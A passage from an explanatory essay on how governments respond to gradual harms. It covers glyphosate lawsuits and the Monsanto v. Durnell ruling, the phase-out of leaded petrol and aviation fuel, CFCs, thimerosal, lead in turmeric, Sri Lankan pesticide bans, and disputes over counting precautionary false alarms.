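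The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a deeper objection, which is that the formula counts only *extra* cases. If a chemical gives a man cancer at 50 that he would otherwise have developed at 70, he loses twenty years of health, but a study that follows people to old age finds no extra case. The true probability of causation can then be much higher than the formula implies, and disease rates alone can't show how much higher. Courts disagree about how to respond. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court treated a relative risk of 2 as roughly the minimum for evidence from such studies, whereas other courts let experts combine a lower figure with evidence about the individual.

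Courts could instead make the company pay every patient in proportion to the probability that it caused their disease. Twenty-eight people would each receive 29 percent of full damages, so the company would pay for about eight cases, the number it caused. But most of the money would go to people it had not harmed, and the eight victims would get less than a third of their losses. Courts have rarely accepted this approach for diseases with several possible causes.

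Legal time limits are another problem for people with illnesses that develop slowly, as they were for 25 of the Minamata claimants in the 2024 Kumamoto ruling.

Some Roundup users have still won large sums. In 2018 a California jury awarded $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper with lymphoma. Judges later cut the award to about $20 million. His lawyers had evidence of his unusually heavy exposure and showed the jury Monsanto's internal emails, so their case did not depend on an average relative risk. Monsanto has won many of the later trials.

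### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

Most of these lawsuits claimed that Monsanto should have warned users about cancer. John Durnell, a Missouri man with lymphoma, had used Roundup for about twenty years, and a jury awarded him roughly $1.25 million on that claim. Monsanto appealed, arguing that federal law did not allow it to add the warning.

The federal pesticide law, FIFRA, requires companies to use a label that EPA has approved and forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. EPA had approved Roundup's label several times without a cancer warning. But FIFRA also bans "misbranded" pesticides, including those that lack a necessary warning, so the Missouri appeals court thought Durnell was asking only for what federal law already required. According to FindLaw, the court added that Monsanto could have asked EPA to change the label.

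On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto, seven to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress wanted uniform labels and put EPA in charge of them, so a state court could not punish a company for using the label EPA had approved. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reports her argument that an approved label could still lack a necessary warning. EPA had once fined Monsanto because a Roundup label the agency had approved did not warn properly about leaks.

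The justices did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. Kavanaugh's position has practical advantages, since a company can't easily print a different label for every state, and EPA's scientists are better placed than a jury to assess dozens of studies. But it makes users depend heavily on EPA, which still has no valid conclusion about glyphosate and human health. Lawsuits had also revealed Monsanto's emails, which EPA's approval process had not done.

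The ruling blocks thousands of pending claims. Ebner (2026), in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, welcomed it as effectively ending every unresolved Roundup suit over a failure to warn. Claims that don't depend on the label, such as those alleging a defective design, may survive. The $7.25 billion settlement in Missouri still offers many users some compensation. The law firm Dechert expects the Court's reasoning to extend to other products with similar federal rules, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics.

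Members of Congress began preparing a response within hours. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, promised a bill to strip pesticide companies of any protection from liability, and by 1 July other lawmakers were "rushing" to draft legislation, according to SEJ's *Congress Members Move To Override Court Ruling On Pesticide Protections* (2026). Congress can reverse the decision with an ordinary law because the Court interpreted a statute, not the Constitution.

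Before the ruling, Luna had persuaded the House to remove a farm bill provision that would have required uniform pesticide labels nationwide, and the Senate's version also left it out. That would have been a victory for people suing Monsanto if the Court had ruled the other way. But the justices found the same protection for Monsanto in existing law, so Luna and her allies would now have to amend FIFRA itself.

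## How leaded petrol was removed: substitutes, costs and measured benefits

When the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's limits on leaded petrol in 1976, most new American cars already needed unleaded fuel because lead would have ruined their catalytic converters. Carmakers that had promoted the additive for decades now wanted it removed, for reasons that had little to do with its effects on children's brains. This makes it hard to tell how much the medical evidence contributed to the end of leaded petrol.

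### The Muskie hearings

In 1966 Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine held hearings on air pollution. According to Needleman and Gee, the Surgeon General, William Stewart, told the senators that children and pregnant women might be especially vulnerable to lead. Muskie asked Robert Kehoe whether a substitute for lead in petrol would be desirable, and Kehoe replied that there was no evidence of a danger to public health. Clair Patterson, who also testified, accused the Public Health Service of violating its duties by working with the lead industry to decide whether the industry's product was safe.

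Needleman and Gee think the hearings ended official complacency about lead. Even so, another seven years passed before the EPA limited lead in petrol.

### The catalytic converter

Muskie later led the Senate's work on the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut the carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in exhaust by about 90 percent. The most practical way to do this was a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe coated inside with a thin layer of platinum or a similar metal. Hot exhaust gases react on the metal's surface and turn mostly into carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the metal and stops the gases from reaching it.

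General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit catalytic converters and that petrol would have to be lead-free. It had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, so it no longer earned anything from the additive. Ethyl's managers felt betrayed and set up a team, the Ethyl Air Conservation Group, to fight regulation.

EPA made petrol stations offer unleaded fuel in time for the 1975 models, which had narrow fuel inlets that only an unleaded nozzle would fit. This protected the catalytic converters, but older cars could burn leaded petrol until they wore out. EPA's medical staff also wanted a health-based limit on lead, partly because they feared that leaded petrol would return if somebody invented a converter that tolerated it.

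The result was the 1973 rule that Ethyl challenged in court. The industry also attacked the rule in the press during that winter's oil crisis. A full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while EPA estimated 30,000.

According to Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, EPA's rule limited the average amount of lead in all the petrol a refinery made, including unleaded. A refinery whose output was half unleaded could therefore meet a limit of half a gram per gallon while putting a full gram in each gallon of leaded petrol. EPA also postponed the first deadline from 1975 to 1979. Total lead use fell anyway, because drivers were scrapping their old cars.

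### The fall in blood lead

A national health survey measured blood lead in 9,933 people across the United States between February 1976 and February 1980. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average blood lead had fallen by 37 percent, from about 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL. The amount of lead in petrol fell by about half over the same period.

Other sources of lead might also have declined in those four years. The EPA study *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) examined this possibility in several ways.

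The timing was the most revealing evidence. Americans drive more in summer, and their blood lead rose each summer and fell each winter. The body clears about half the lead in blood in a month, so petrol from two months ago should affect blood lead about half as much as last month's petrol, and the team found that it did. A general downward trend in lead exposure would not produce this pattern.

The evidence counts against the main rival explanation for the fall in blood lead, which was reduced exposure to old paint. Adults' blood lead fell by almost as much as children's, although adults seldom eat paint. The fall was also similar in suburbs, which had fewer old houses, and clean-up programmes had reached only about 50,000 of the 30 million homes with lead paint.

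When Schwartz and colleagues allowed for differences between locations, their estimate of petrol's effect changed by only about 5 percent. The check mattered because the survey teams had moved from place to place, and the areas they visited last might have been cleaner.

An experiment in Turin, Italy, provided more direct evidence that lead from petrol entered people's blood. Lead from different mines contains different proportions of heavier and lighter atoms, called isotopes. In the 1970s, suppliers switched the city's petrol to lead with a distinctive mixture, and the same mixture began to appear in residents' blood. The researchers concluded that at least a quarter of the residents' blood lead came from petrol.

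In the American data, petrol seemed to account for about 9 µg/dL of blood lead, or more than half the average. The Turin estimate is lower, partly because the experiment ended before people's blood had fully adjusted. The exact share is uncertain, but all these results would be very hard to explain if petrol were not a major source.

### Why the Reagan administration tightened the limit

In 1981 President Reagan's Task Force on Regulatory Relief wanted to relax the lead rules. Small refineries were struggling to meet them because they lacked the equipment to make high-octane (knock-resistant) petrol without lead. The makers of the additive argued that lead was disappearing anyway.

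Health officials and environmental groups objected, and they now had the blood survey to support them. Several large refiners also changed sides because they had already paid for new equipment and did not want smaller competitors to avoid the same expense. In 1982 EPA tightened the rules instead, setting a limit of 1.1 grams of lead in each gallon of *leaded* petrol, so refiners could no longer use unleaded sales to offset the lead in it.

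To make the lead limit easier for small refineries to meet, EPA let companies trade lead allowances. A refinery that used 1.0 gram per gallon could sell its unused allowance to one that used 1.2, as long as the average stayed within the limit. Cars released the lead wherever people drove, so trading did not concentrate pollution around the refineries that bought allowances. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the scheme, argues that trading's greatest contribution was political, because it reconciled a stricter limit with the administration's promise of relief.

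### The 1985 cost-benefit analysis

Schwartz and colleagues mainly had to calculate whether a much lower limit would be worth the cost. EPA proposed to cut the limit on lead from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. The table gives their estimates for 1986 in 1983 dollars.

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| **Cost of extra refining** | 608 |
| **Benefits:** | |
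| Children's medical care and extra schooling | 600 |
| Lower maintenance costs for cars | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Less pollution from damaged converters | 222 |
| Lower blood pressure in men | 5,897 |

The team expected about 172,000 children to avoid a blood lead level above 25 µg/dL, and counted savings of $900 in medical costs and $2,600 in special teaching for each. This estimate was cautious because it left out any benefit to children who would have been below 25 anyway, and any lasting damage to those above it.

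The blood pressure estimate was much less certain. It came mostly from valuing 5,160 avoided deaths at $1 million each, and it relied on new studies showing that men with more lead in their blood had higher blood pressure. EPA therefore did not use it to justify the rule. Without it, the benefits still exceeded the costs by $1.3 billion.

Lead and the chemicals added with it corroded exhaust pipes and fouled spark plugs. Savings on maintenance and fuel alone exceeded the refining cost, so the rule would have been worthwhile even if lead were harmless to people.

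However, drivers had little reason to switch on their own. Unleaded petrol cost less than 2 cents a gallon more to make than leaded, but petrol stations charged about 7 cents more for it. Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year at 15 miles per gallon would save about $47 by buying leaded petrol and lose about $17 in extra maintenance. The EPA found in 1983 that about 15 percent of cars with catalytic converters were running on leaded fuel, which ruined the converters.

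EPA adopted the new limits in March 1985. It did not ban lead outright because lead left a coating that protected the valves of some older engines. According to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), EPA had concluded from three studies that these engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams of lead per gallon.

EPA also let refiners that used less lead than allowed in 1985 save the unused allowance for the next two years. They saved 10.6 billion grams, more than EPA had predicted, and by 1987 over half of the lead in American petrol was covered by traded allowances. Newell and Rogers think saving and trading allowances reduced costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, though EPA kept no proper record of prices. The scheme also attracted hundreds of fuel blenders, who diluted leaded petrol with alcohol and sold the allowances this freed. Many of them sent EPA reports full of errors, which made cheating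 harder to catch.

### Britain and Germany

In 1971 Britain's Chief Medical Officer advised that lead in the air should not rise further. The government planned to cut the lead in petrol in stages by 1976, but postponed the cuts. West Germany made faster cuts and kept to its schedule, reaching 0.15 grams per litre in 1976. In Needleman and Gee's chapter, the policy analyst Nigel Haigh suggests that Britain may have been slower because it had Europe's largest factory for lead additives.

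A British expert committee reported in 1980 that it could not reach clear conclusions about the effect of small amounts of lead on children's intelligence. The following year, the government decided to adopt the German limit on lead in petrol but not to require unleaded fuel. The health and environment ministries had wanted to go further but lost the argument to the transport and energy ministries and the Treasury.

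The Campaign for Lead Free Air (CLEAR) then began lobbying with money from a millionaire property developer. In April 1983 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended that all new cars run on unleaded petrol. The government accepted the recommendation within half an hour. Haigh attributes this speed to the campaign and an approaching general election, since the policy had changed much more than the scientific evidence over two years.

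Britain could not require unleaded petrol without a change in European law, and the European Commission at first reacted negatively. But Germans were alarmed about dying forests, which they blamed partly on exhaust fumes. Their government wanted cars to have catalytic converters, which need unleaded petrol, so it supported Britain. The resulting directive of 1985 required unleaded petrol to be on sale throughout the European Community by October 1989.

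Prices then made a large difference to how quickly drivers switched. Germany taxed unleaded petrol less than leaded, and by 1986 unleaded was cheaper. By 1995 unleaded had more than 80 percent of the market in Germany but less than 30 percent in France, Greece and Portugal, although people there had access to the same medical research. Britain ended general sales of leaded petrol at the end of 1999.

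### The end of leaded petrol worldwide

Poorer countries mostly acted later. In 2001 governments in sub-Saharan Africa agreed in Dakar to end leaded petrol, and they had stopped using it by the start of 2006. The UN Environment Programme helped by bringing governments together with oil and car companies. Countries that imported their petrol could order unleaded instead, but those with old refineries had to rebuild them or start importing.

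Innospec, which made the petrol additive tetraethyl lead in England, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed Indonesian officials to keep buying it. Algeria was the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, and its supplies ran out in July 2021.

### Health evidence and the cost of substitutes

Newell and Rogers report an estimate that health rules limiting refineries' use of lead caused about 36 percent of the decline of lead in American petrol between 1979 and 1988. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that had catalytic converters. The new cars alone would eventually have removed most of the lead, but the rules cut it by 1981 to a level it would otherwise not have reached until about 1987.

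This comparison somewhat understates the influence of the health evidence. Concern about health, mainly the effects of smog, produced the Clean Air Act, which led carmakers to adopt the converter. West Germany's limits of 1972 and 1976 are also hard to attribute to converters, because its cars did not yet have them. Haigh says both governments' first decisions followed scientific advice and came without much public pressure.

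The cost of substitutes also mattered, and it fell over time. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee telling him over dinner that the company had decided against spending $100 million on a safer additive because it expected petrol sales to level off. The account rests on Needleman's memory of a conversation after a good deal of wine, but the reasoning is plausible. Once new cars had catalytic converters, which required unleaded petrol, refiners bought the equipment to make it, and making more became cheaper. The EPA could impose a very strict limit by 1985 partly because refiners had already paid for much of the change to comply with an earlier rule.

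Refiners replaced about a third of the octane lost in the final cuts in lead with other additives, including MTBE, which later leaked into groundwater. Several states banned MTBE, and refiners replaced much of it with ethanol, which Thomas Midgley had promoted in 1921.

### What the delay cost

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points because of lead, or about 2.6 each. People born in the late 1960s had lost nearly six on average. Blood surveys were available only from 1976 onwards, so the researchers used petrol sales to estimate how much lead earlier generations had absorbed. They had to assume that petrol sales and blood lead had the same relationship in 1950 as in 1980, although food cans and fresh lead paint were more important sources of lead in the earlier year.

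Their total also includes lead from every source, so it isn't an estimate of the harm caused by the delay in removing lead from petrol. That harm can be roughly estimated for the late 1970s. The average American child had a blood lead level of 13.7 µg/dL in 1976, and petrol accounted for about 9 of that. With only the remaining 4.7 µg/dL, a child would have scored nearly three IQ points higher according to the curve from Bruce Lanphear's pooled analysis, or 1.8 points higher according to the straight line that Lanphear's critics fitted. With about 3.3 million births a year, children lost between 6 and 10 million IQ points for each year of delay at that level of exposure. The dispute over the shape of the curve matters less here than it does for children today, because exposures were so much higher.

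Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank made a much larger estimate in 2023, for lead from all sources worldwide. They calculated that in 2019 lead lowered young children's IQs by a total of 765 million points and killed 5.5 million adults through heart disease and strokes. They put the total cost at $6 trillion, or 6.9 percent of the world's income.

Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's estimate of deaths was about six times that of the Global Burden of Disease project, a standard source that counted only the harm lead does by raising blood pressure. They also included other ways lead might damage the heart. Roy Harrison, an air pollution scientist at the University of Birmingham, objected that they had applied results from American surveys to the whole world, and that many countries had few blood tests. The Global Burden of Disease project has since raised its estimate to about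 1.5 million deaths for 2021.

These global figures don't measure the current effects of leaded petrol. Most people with high blood lead today get it from other sources, such as battery recycling, cookware, pottery and adulterated spices. Some older adults who die of heart disease breathed leaded exhaust for decades, but nobody can say with much confidence how many of those deaths it caused.

### Aviation petrol

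Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded petrol. The usual American grade, 100LL, can contain about 2 grams of lead per gallon, some twenty times the limit that EPA set for cars in 1986. These aircraft now produce about 70 percent of US lead emissions to air. They have no catalytic converters, so the case for removing the lead depends almost entirely on health.

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, asked EPA in 2006 to rule that lead emissions from aircraft were dangerous. EPA did so in October 2023. By then there was no serious doubt about lead's effects on children. The ruling requires the government to write regulations but does not itself limit the lead in fuel. A law Congress passed in 2024 requires most airports that sell leaded fuel to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless a suitable replacement becomes available sooner.

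In July 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its plan to replace leaded aviation fuel. Ryan (2026), in *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*, reports that the agency aims to end its use by the end of 2030, and by the end of 2032 in Alaska. Of the three candidate fuels, the FAA has approved G100UL and 100R for different ranges of aircraft, while UL100E is still being tested. Before using any of these fuels, each aircraft will need at least a new label, revised operating instructions and a logbook entry, and some will also need engine changes.

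A pilot can mix any of the three with 100LL, but their makers do not support mixing them with one another, so a pilot using one might land at an airport that sells only another. The FAA plans to test mixtures and expects to publish firm schedules in late 2027. Ryan (2026) points out in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* that the plan does not define how widely available a new fuel must be before leaded petrol can be withdrawn. The FAA also doesn't know what the changes will cost or who will pay.

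Caution about removing lead from fuel is easier to defend for aircraft than it was for cars. The University of North Dakota's flying school switched to an unleaded fuel in 2023 but returned to leaded fuel within months after finding unusual valve wear in its engines. Such wear could cause an aircraft to crash, whereas a car would only need repairs. The FAA therefore has to weigh the sudden danger to people on board against the gradual harm of lead to children who live near airports.

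Alaska has the hardest practical problem in switching to unleaded aviation fuel, because many remote villages rely on piston aircraft for medical care and supplies. *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots' Input on Unleaded Avgas* (Ryan, 2026) reports that barges deliver much of the villages' aviation fuel in summer, and that villages may store it for a year or more. Many rural airports have only one tank, so they can't stock leaded and unleaded fuel separately while pilots prepare their aircraft for the change.

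## Cases that do not fit the pattern: fast responses, ignored disasters and false alarms

The United States took 48 years after the first public warning about leaded petrol to limit the lead in it. It banned the gas in spray cans only four years after the first warning, although nobody had yet measured any damage and people were not expected to be harmed for decades. Governments can evidently act quickly on gradual harm, but they have also been slow to restrict products that kill within days.

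### CFCs, 1974 to 1987

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to push the contents out of spray cans and to cool refrigerators. CFCs seemed ideal because they were stable, non-flammable and hardly poisonous. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that the stability of CFCs made them dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would eventually cause more skin cancer.

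This was a prediction from laboratory chemistry, as the industry pointed out. But many Americans stopped buying spray cans, one large manufacturer gave up CFCs in 1975, and in 1978 federal agencies banned them in nearly all sprays. The ban cost little because other gases worked just as well and some were cheaper. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and insulating foam, so the government did not restrict them there, and by the mid-1980s growth in those uses had cancelled out much of the reduction.

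In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They soon tightened the agreement, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996.

The Antarctic ozone hole makes the Montreal Protocol a less perfect example of action without a disaster. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks relied on models of global ozone and did not discuss Antarctica, because nobody had yet proved what caused the hole. Still, the delegates and the voters at home had heard of it. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had also begun to support international limits in 1986. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of its sales, and it could expect to sell the substitutes.

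People have used the history of CFCs to support opposite conclusions. The European Environment Agency included CFCs in its first collection of late responses, and its *In conclusion* lists them among the monopolies that prolonged harm. Critics of regulation have called ozone loss a false alarm. A partial ban took four years and a treaty took 13, which was quick compared with the responses to lead and mercury. It was still slow for a chemical that stays in the air for decades, since scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover until about 2066.

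### The mercury preservative in vaccines

Thimerosal is a preservative that stops bacteria from growing in multi-dose vaccine vials. It is about half mercury by weight. The body breaks it down into *ethyl*mercury, a different compound from the methylmercury in fish.

In 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added up the mercury in the recommended childhood vaccines. A baby who had all of them could receive 187.5 micrograms in six months, or about 1 microgram a day. For a 5-kilogram baby that is 0.2 micrograms per kilogram a day, twice the EPA's reference dose for methylmercury but within the looser limits of other agencies. The mercury in the vaccines was ethylmercury, from the preservative thimerosal. Nobody had set a limit for ethylmercury, and there was no evidence that the vaccines had harmed anyone. In July the US Public Health Service and the American Academy of Pediatrics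 nevertheless asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal as soon as possible. By 2001 new supplies of routine vaccines for young children contained none or only traces, apart from some flu vaccines.

Later research found no sign that thimerosal had harmed children's development. Ethylmercury leaves a baby's blood within days or weeks, much faster than methylmercury. A Danish study of 467,450 children found autism no more common among those whose vaccine had contained thimerosal. American researchers tested 1,047 children on 42 measures of language, memory, attention and other abilities. They found only a few small associations with mercury exposure, and some of those favoured the children who had received more mercury.

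However, the decision caused harm. Officials had also advised delaying the first hepatitis B vaccination for babies whose mothers were not infected. About one hospital in ten stopped vaccinating newborns altogether, including those at high risk. In Michigan, a three-month-old baby died of hepatitis B after staff failed to identify the mother's infection. Vaccination at birth would probably have prevented the death.

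The officials expected that removing the mercury-based preservative thimerosal would reassure parents, but many took it as an admission of harm. The belief that thimerosal causes autism has persisted despite the evidence against it, and in July 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., endorsed removing it from the remaining flu vaccines. The academy had changed its mind about thimerosal's use abroad by 2012, when it supported keeping it in vaccines for poorer countries, where multi-dose vials are cheaper and easier to keep cold.

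### Lead in turmeric

Some traders in Bangladesh used to polish turmeric roots with lead chromate, a yellow paint pigment, to make them brighter. Farmers told Undark that the practice spread after a flood in 1988 darkened the crop (*The Vice of Spice*). One trader, Mohammad Abdullah Sheikh, used the pigment for most of his career but never ate the treated spice at home.

For decades nobody connected this with lead poisoning. In 2014 researchers reported that contaminated turmeric was raising lead levels in rural children. Jenna Forsyth, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, tested rice, soil and food containers for the source of lead in pregnant women's blood before she found it in their turmeric. Her team then compared lead isotopes, the method used in Turin to trace petrol lead, and turmeric was the closest match to the lead in the women's blood.

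When the team published its findings in 2019, the head of Bangladesh's Food Safety Authority began a campaign almost at once. Officials distributed about 50,000 flyers and raided the country's largest wholesale spice market with a hand-held X-ray device that detects lead on the spot. They seized nearly 2,000 pounds of turmeric and fined two wholesalers a total of about $9,000. The share of market samples containing lead fell from 47 percent in 2019 to about 5 percent within months, and to zero in 2021.

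The raid solved a problem that individual traders could not. Sheikh said that wholesalers had sometimes refused turmeric without the pigment, so honest traders lost sales. Once everybody expected a fine for adding it, untreated roots no longer had to compete with brighter ones.

The campaign's effect on lead in people is less clear. The researchers tested only 15 mill workers before and after, and their blood lead levels fell by a median of 30 percent. According to the Center for Global Development, the share of young children in Dhaka, the capital, with more than 5 µg/dL in their blood fell from over 75 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2025. However, the two surveys covered different ages, and turmeric was already clean by the first one. The national figure in 2025 was 38 percent (*4 out of 10 children have worrisome lead levels in blood*, The Financial Express). UNICEF names chilli powder,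 paint, toys and cosmetics among the remaining sources (*UNICEF warns of lead exposure from food, toys, cosmetics*, 2025).

The same pigment is still common in eastern India. Forsyth, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Systemic drivers of toxic food adulteration*, tested 503 samples of turmeric from 34 cities and found that 30 percent exceeded India's legal limit. They also interviewed food safety officers, who generally prioritised problems that were visible or made people ill quickly. Customers complained about dirty restaurants and spoiled food, which an officer could confirm by looking. A laboratory needed nearly two weeks to prove that turmeric contained lead chromate.

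Those interviews are some of the most direct evidence that regulators put sudden harm first. But Bangladesh had also gone several years without enforcing its rule against lead in turmeric, and its priorities changed within months. The campaign there cost less than $1 million. Forsyth and colleagues estimate that ending the practice in the Indian state of Bihar would raise children's IQs by between 0.3 and 2.3 points.

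### Pesticide deaths in Sri Lanka

Visible deaths are not enough to make governments act, and they have been slow to ban the most poisonous pesticides. In the early 2010s, more than 100,000 people a year died by suicide using pesticides, mostly in rural Asia. Many had acted in a crisis that would have passed, and they died because the product within reach was exceptionally toxic.

In 1982 the physician Jerry Jeyaratnam and colleagues reported that pesticides were putting about 13,000 Sri Lankans in hospital each year and killing about 1,000. The government banned two of the worst products in 1984, but others replaced them. The government did not finish removing the class of pesticides that the World Health Organization rates most hazardous until 1995, 13 years after the report. The world also took 13 years to agree on CFCs, and the Japanese government took 12 to admit the cause of Minamata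 disease.

The bans worked well. Sri Lanka's suicide rate halved between 1995 and 2005, from 47 to 24 per 100,000 people. David Gunnell and colleagues calculated that there were 19,800 fewer suicides from 1996 to 2005 than in the ten years before. Social changes may also have contributed, but the decline was mainly in poisonings, and it did not follow the trends in unemployment, divorce or the civil war. People went on poisoning themselves, but far more survived. Rice yields did not fall noticeably, because farmers had other ways to control pests.

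These deaths were acute, but they happened one at a time, in villages, rather than in a single night as at Bhopal. Officials could also treat each death as a matter of mental health or family trouble and overlook the product. The country moved faster against a suspected gradual harm when it banned glyphosate in 2015 over an unproven link to kidney disease. It dropped the ban in 2022.

### How *Late lessons* chose its cases

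The European Environment Agency's two volumes deal almost entirely with correct warnings that people ignored, so they contain little about warnings that governments heeded or that turned out to be wrong. While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions two candidates for later study, the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and the millennium computer bug.

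For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find regulations that somebody had called unnecessary. They found 88, most of them in four books or articles by critics of regulation. Four of the 88 met both conditions for a false alarm: the authorities had acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist.

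| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Real risk** | 28 | Acid rain |
| **Still uncertain** | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| **Alarm, but no regulation** | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| **Critics defined the risk too narrowly** | 7 | Nuclear power |
| **Trade-off between two risks** | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| **False alarm** | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false alarms concerned a gradual harm from a product. From 1977, American packets of the sweetener saccharin carried a warning because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism does not seem to operate in people. The FDA also delayed approval of irradiated food for years, and the food turned out to be safe to eat. The third false alarm was about a crop disease, which led the US government to encourage farmers to plant extra maize in 1971.

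The fourth and most harmful false alarm was a response to a sudden threat. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme in December, because a paralysing nerve disease was more common among vaccinated people. Doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease and six deaths, and the flu epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was reasonable at the time, since the strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19.

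### Objections to the count

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, complained that an earlier version of this study labelled uncertain risks as "real". He thought the researchers had sometimes treated a disputed statistical link as a proven cause, or a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a fact, which would make a false alarm look like a real danger. The published list gives his complaint some support. For example, it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA considers it generally safe.

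The rule for uncertain cases also makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can seldom show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category for "probably not" causing cancer. The uncertain group is therefore eight times as large as the false-alarm group, and some of its cases may have been misclassified. In 2024, a large review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones were not linked to brain cancer, although few governments had restricted them.

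Silicone breast implants show how hard it can be to classify a case as a false alarm. The FDA restricted them in 1992 over fears that they caused immune disease, and in 1999 an expert committee found no good evidence that they did. But regulators later linked some textured implants to a rare lymphoma, which nobody had been worried about in 1992.

Thimerosal is missing from the list. Hansen and Tickner discuss only the separate scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and wrongly suggest that the suspected culprit there was thimerosal, which that vaccine never contained. The 1999 decision might not have met their definition anyway, because officials asked manufacturers to change the vaccines but did not order them to. A count limited to formal regulation leaves out some effective and costly kinds of precaution.

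Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so others could try. But a better classification would not be enough to support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Because they started with accusations of over-regulation, they could find out how many of those accusations were sound, but not how often precaution is mistaken. That would require a representative set of precautionary decisions, including ones no critic had written about.

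The European Environment Agency uses the result to argue that more false alarms would be worth accepting, because a government can lift a mistaken restriction but can't undo the extinction of a species or retrieve a persistent chemical. This is a good argument for restricting chemicals like CFCs. It is weaker for restricting medicines and vaccines, because people who go without protection may die before anyone corrects the mistake.

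### Precaution has victims too

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made that objection the centre of *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that societies become safer mainly through trial and error and by growing richer, and that banning any trial that might cause harm also prevents discoveries that would have saved lives. The victims of such a ban are as hard to identify as the victims of low-level lead exposure, since nobody knows who would have lived if a particular drug had gone on sale.

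However, trial and error works only if people notice the error. It suits a new tool that injures its users in the first week much better than an additive whose effects take fifty years to measure. Wildavsky's judgement of which alarms were false was also unreliable. He dismissed acid rain and global warming, both of which Hansen and Tickner classify as real.

Cass Sunstein argues that precaution can forbid every option. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he also suggests that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people look at some of the risks and not others. They mind a new loss more than a missed benefit, tend to assume that nature is safe, and may think about how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. The thimerosal decision fits this account, because officials concentrated on the mercury in the vaccine and some hospitals then overlooked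 the risk from the virus.

Sunstein criticises a strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires the promoter of an activity to prove it safe. He quotes a much milder form from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures. The milder form allows a government to compare risks. Sunstein also accepts that governments responded too slowly to asbestos and several other real dangers, so he disagrees with the European Environment Agency more about the remedy than the history.

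Regulators can sometimes reduce one risk without increasing another. In the 1970s American officials learned that nitrites, which prevent botulism, a deadly kind of food poisoning, in bacon, could form cancer-causing chemicals. A ban might have brought botulism back. In 1978 they instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Over the next 20 years the nitrite left in cured meat fell by four fifths, and the protection against botulism remained.

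### A random sample of risks

The political scientist David Vogel argued in 2012 that American rules were usually stricter than European ones until about 1990, when the two changed places. The Regulatory Review gives ozone-depleting chemicals as an example from the earlier period. Many people believe Europe is the more cautious of the two, and well-known cases such as genetically modified food seem to confirm it.

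*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) tested such claims on 100 risks drawn at random from 2,878 in published lists. It compared the European and American rules on each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004, scoring +1 when Europe was stricter, −1 when the United States was, and 0 for a tie. On average there was no significant difference. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 of the risks and the United States on 14, and by 2004 Europe's average lead was less than 0.1 points.

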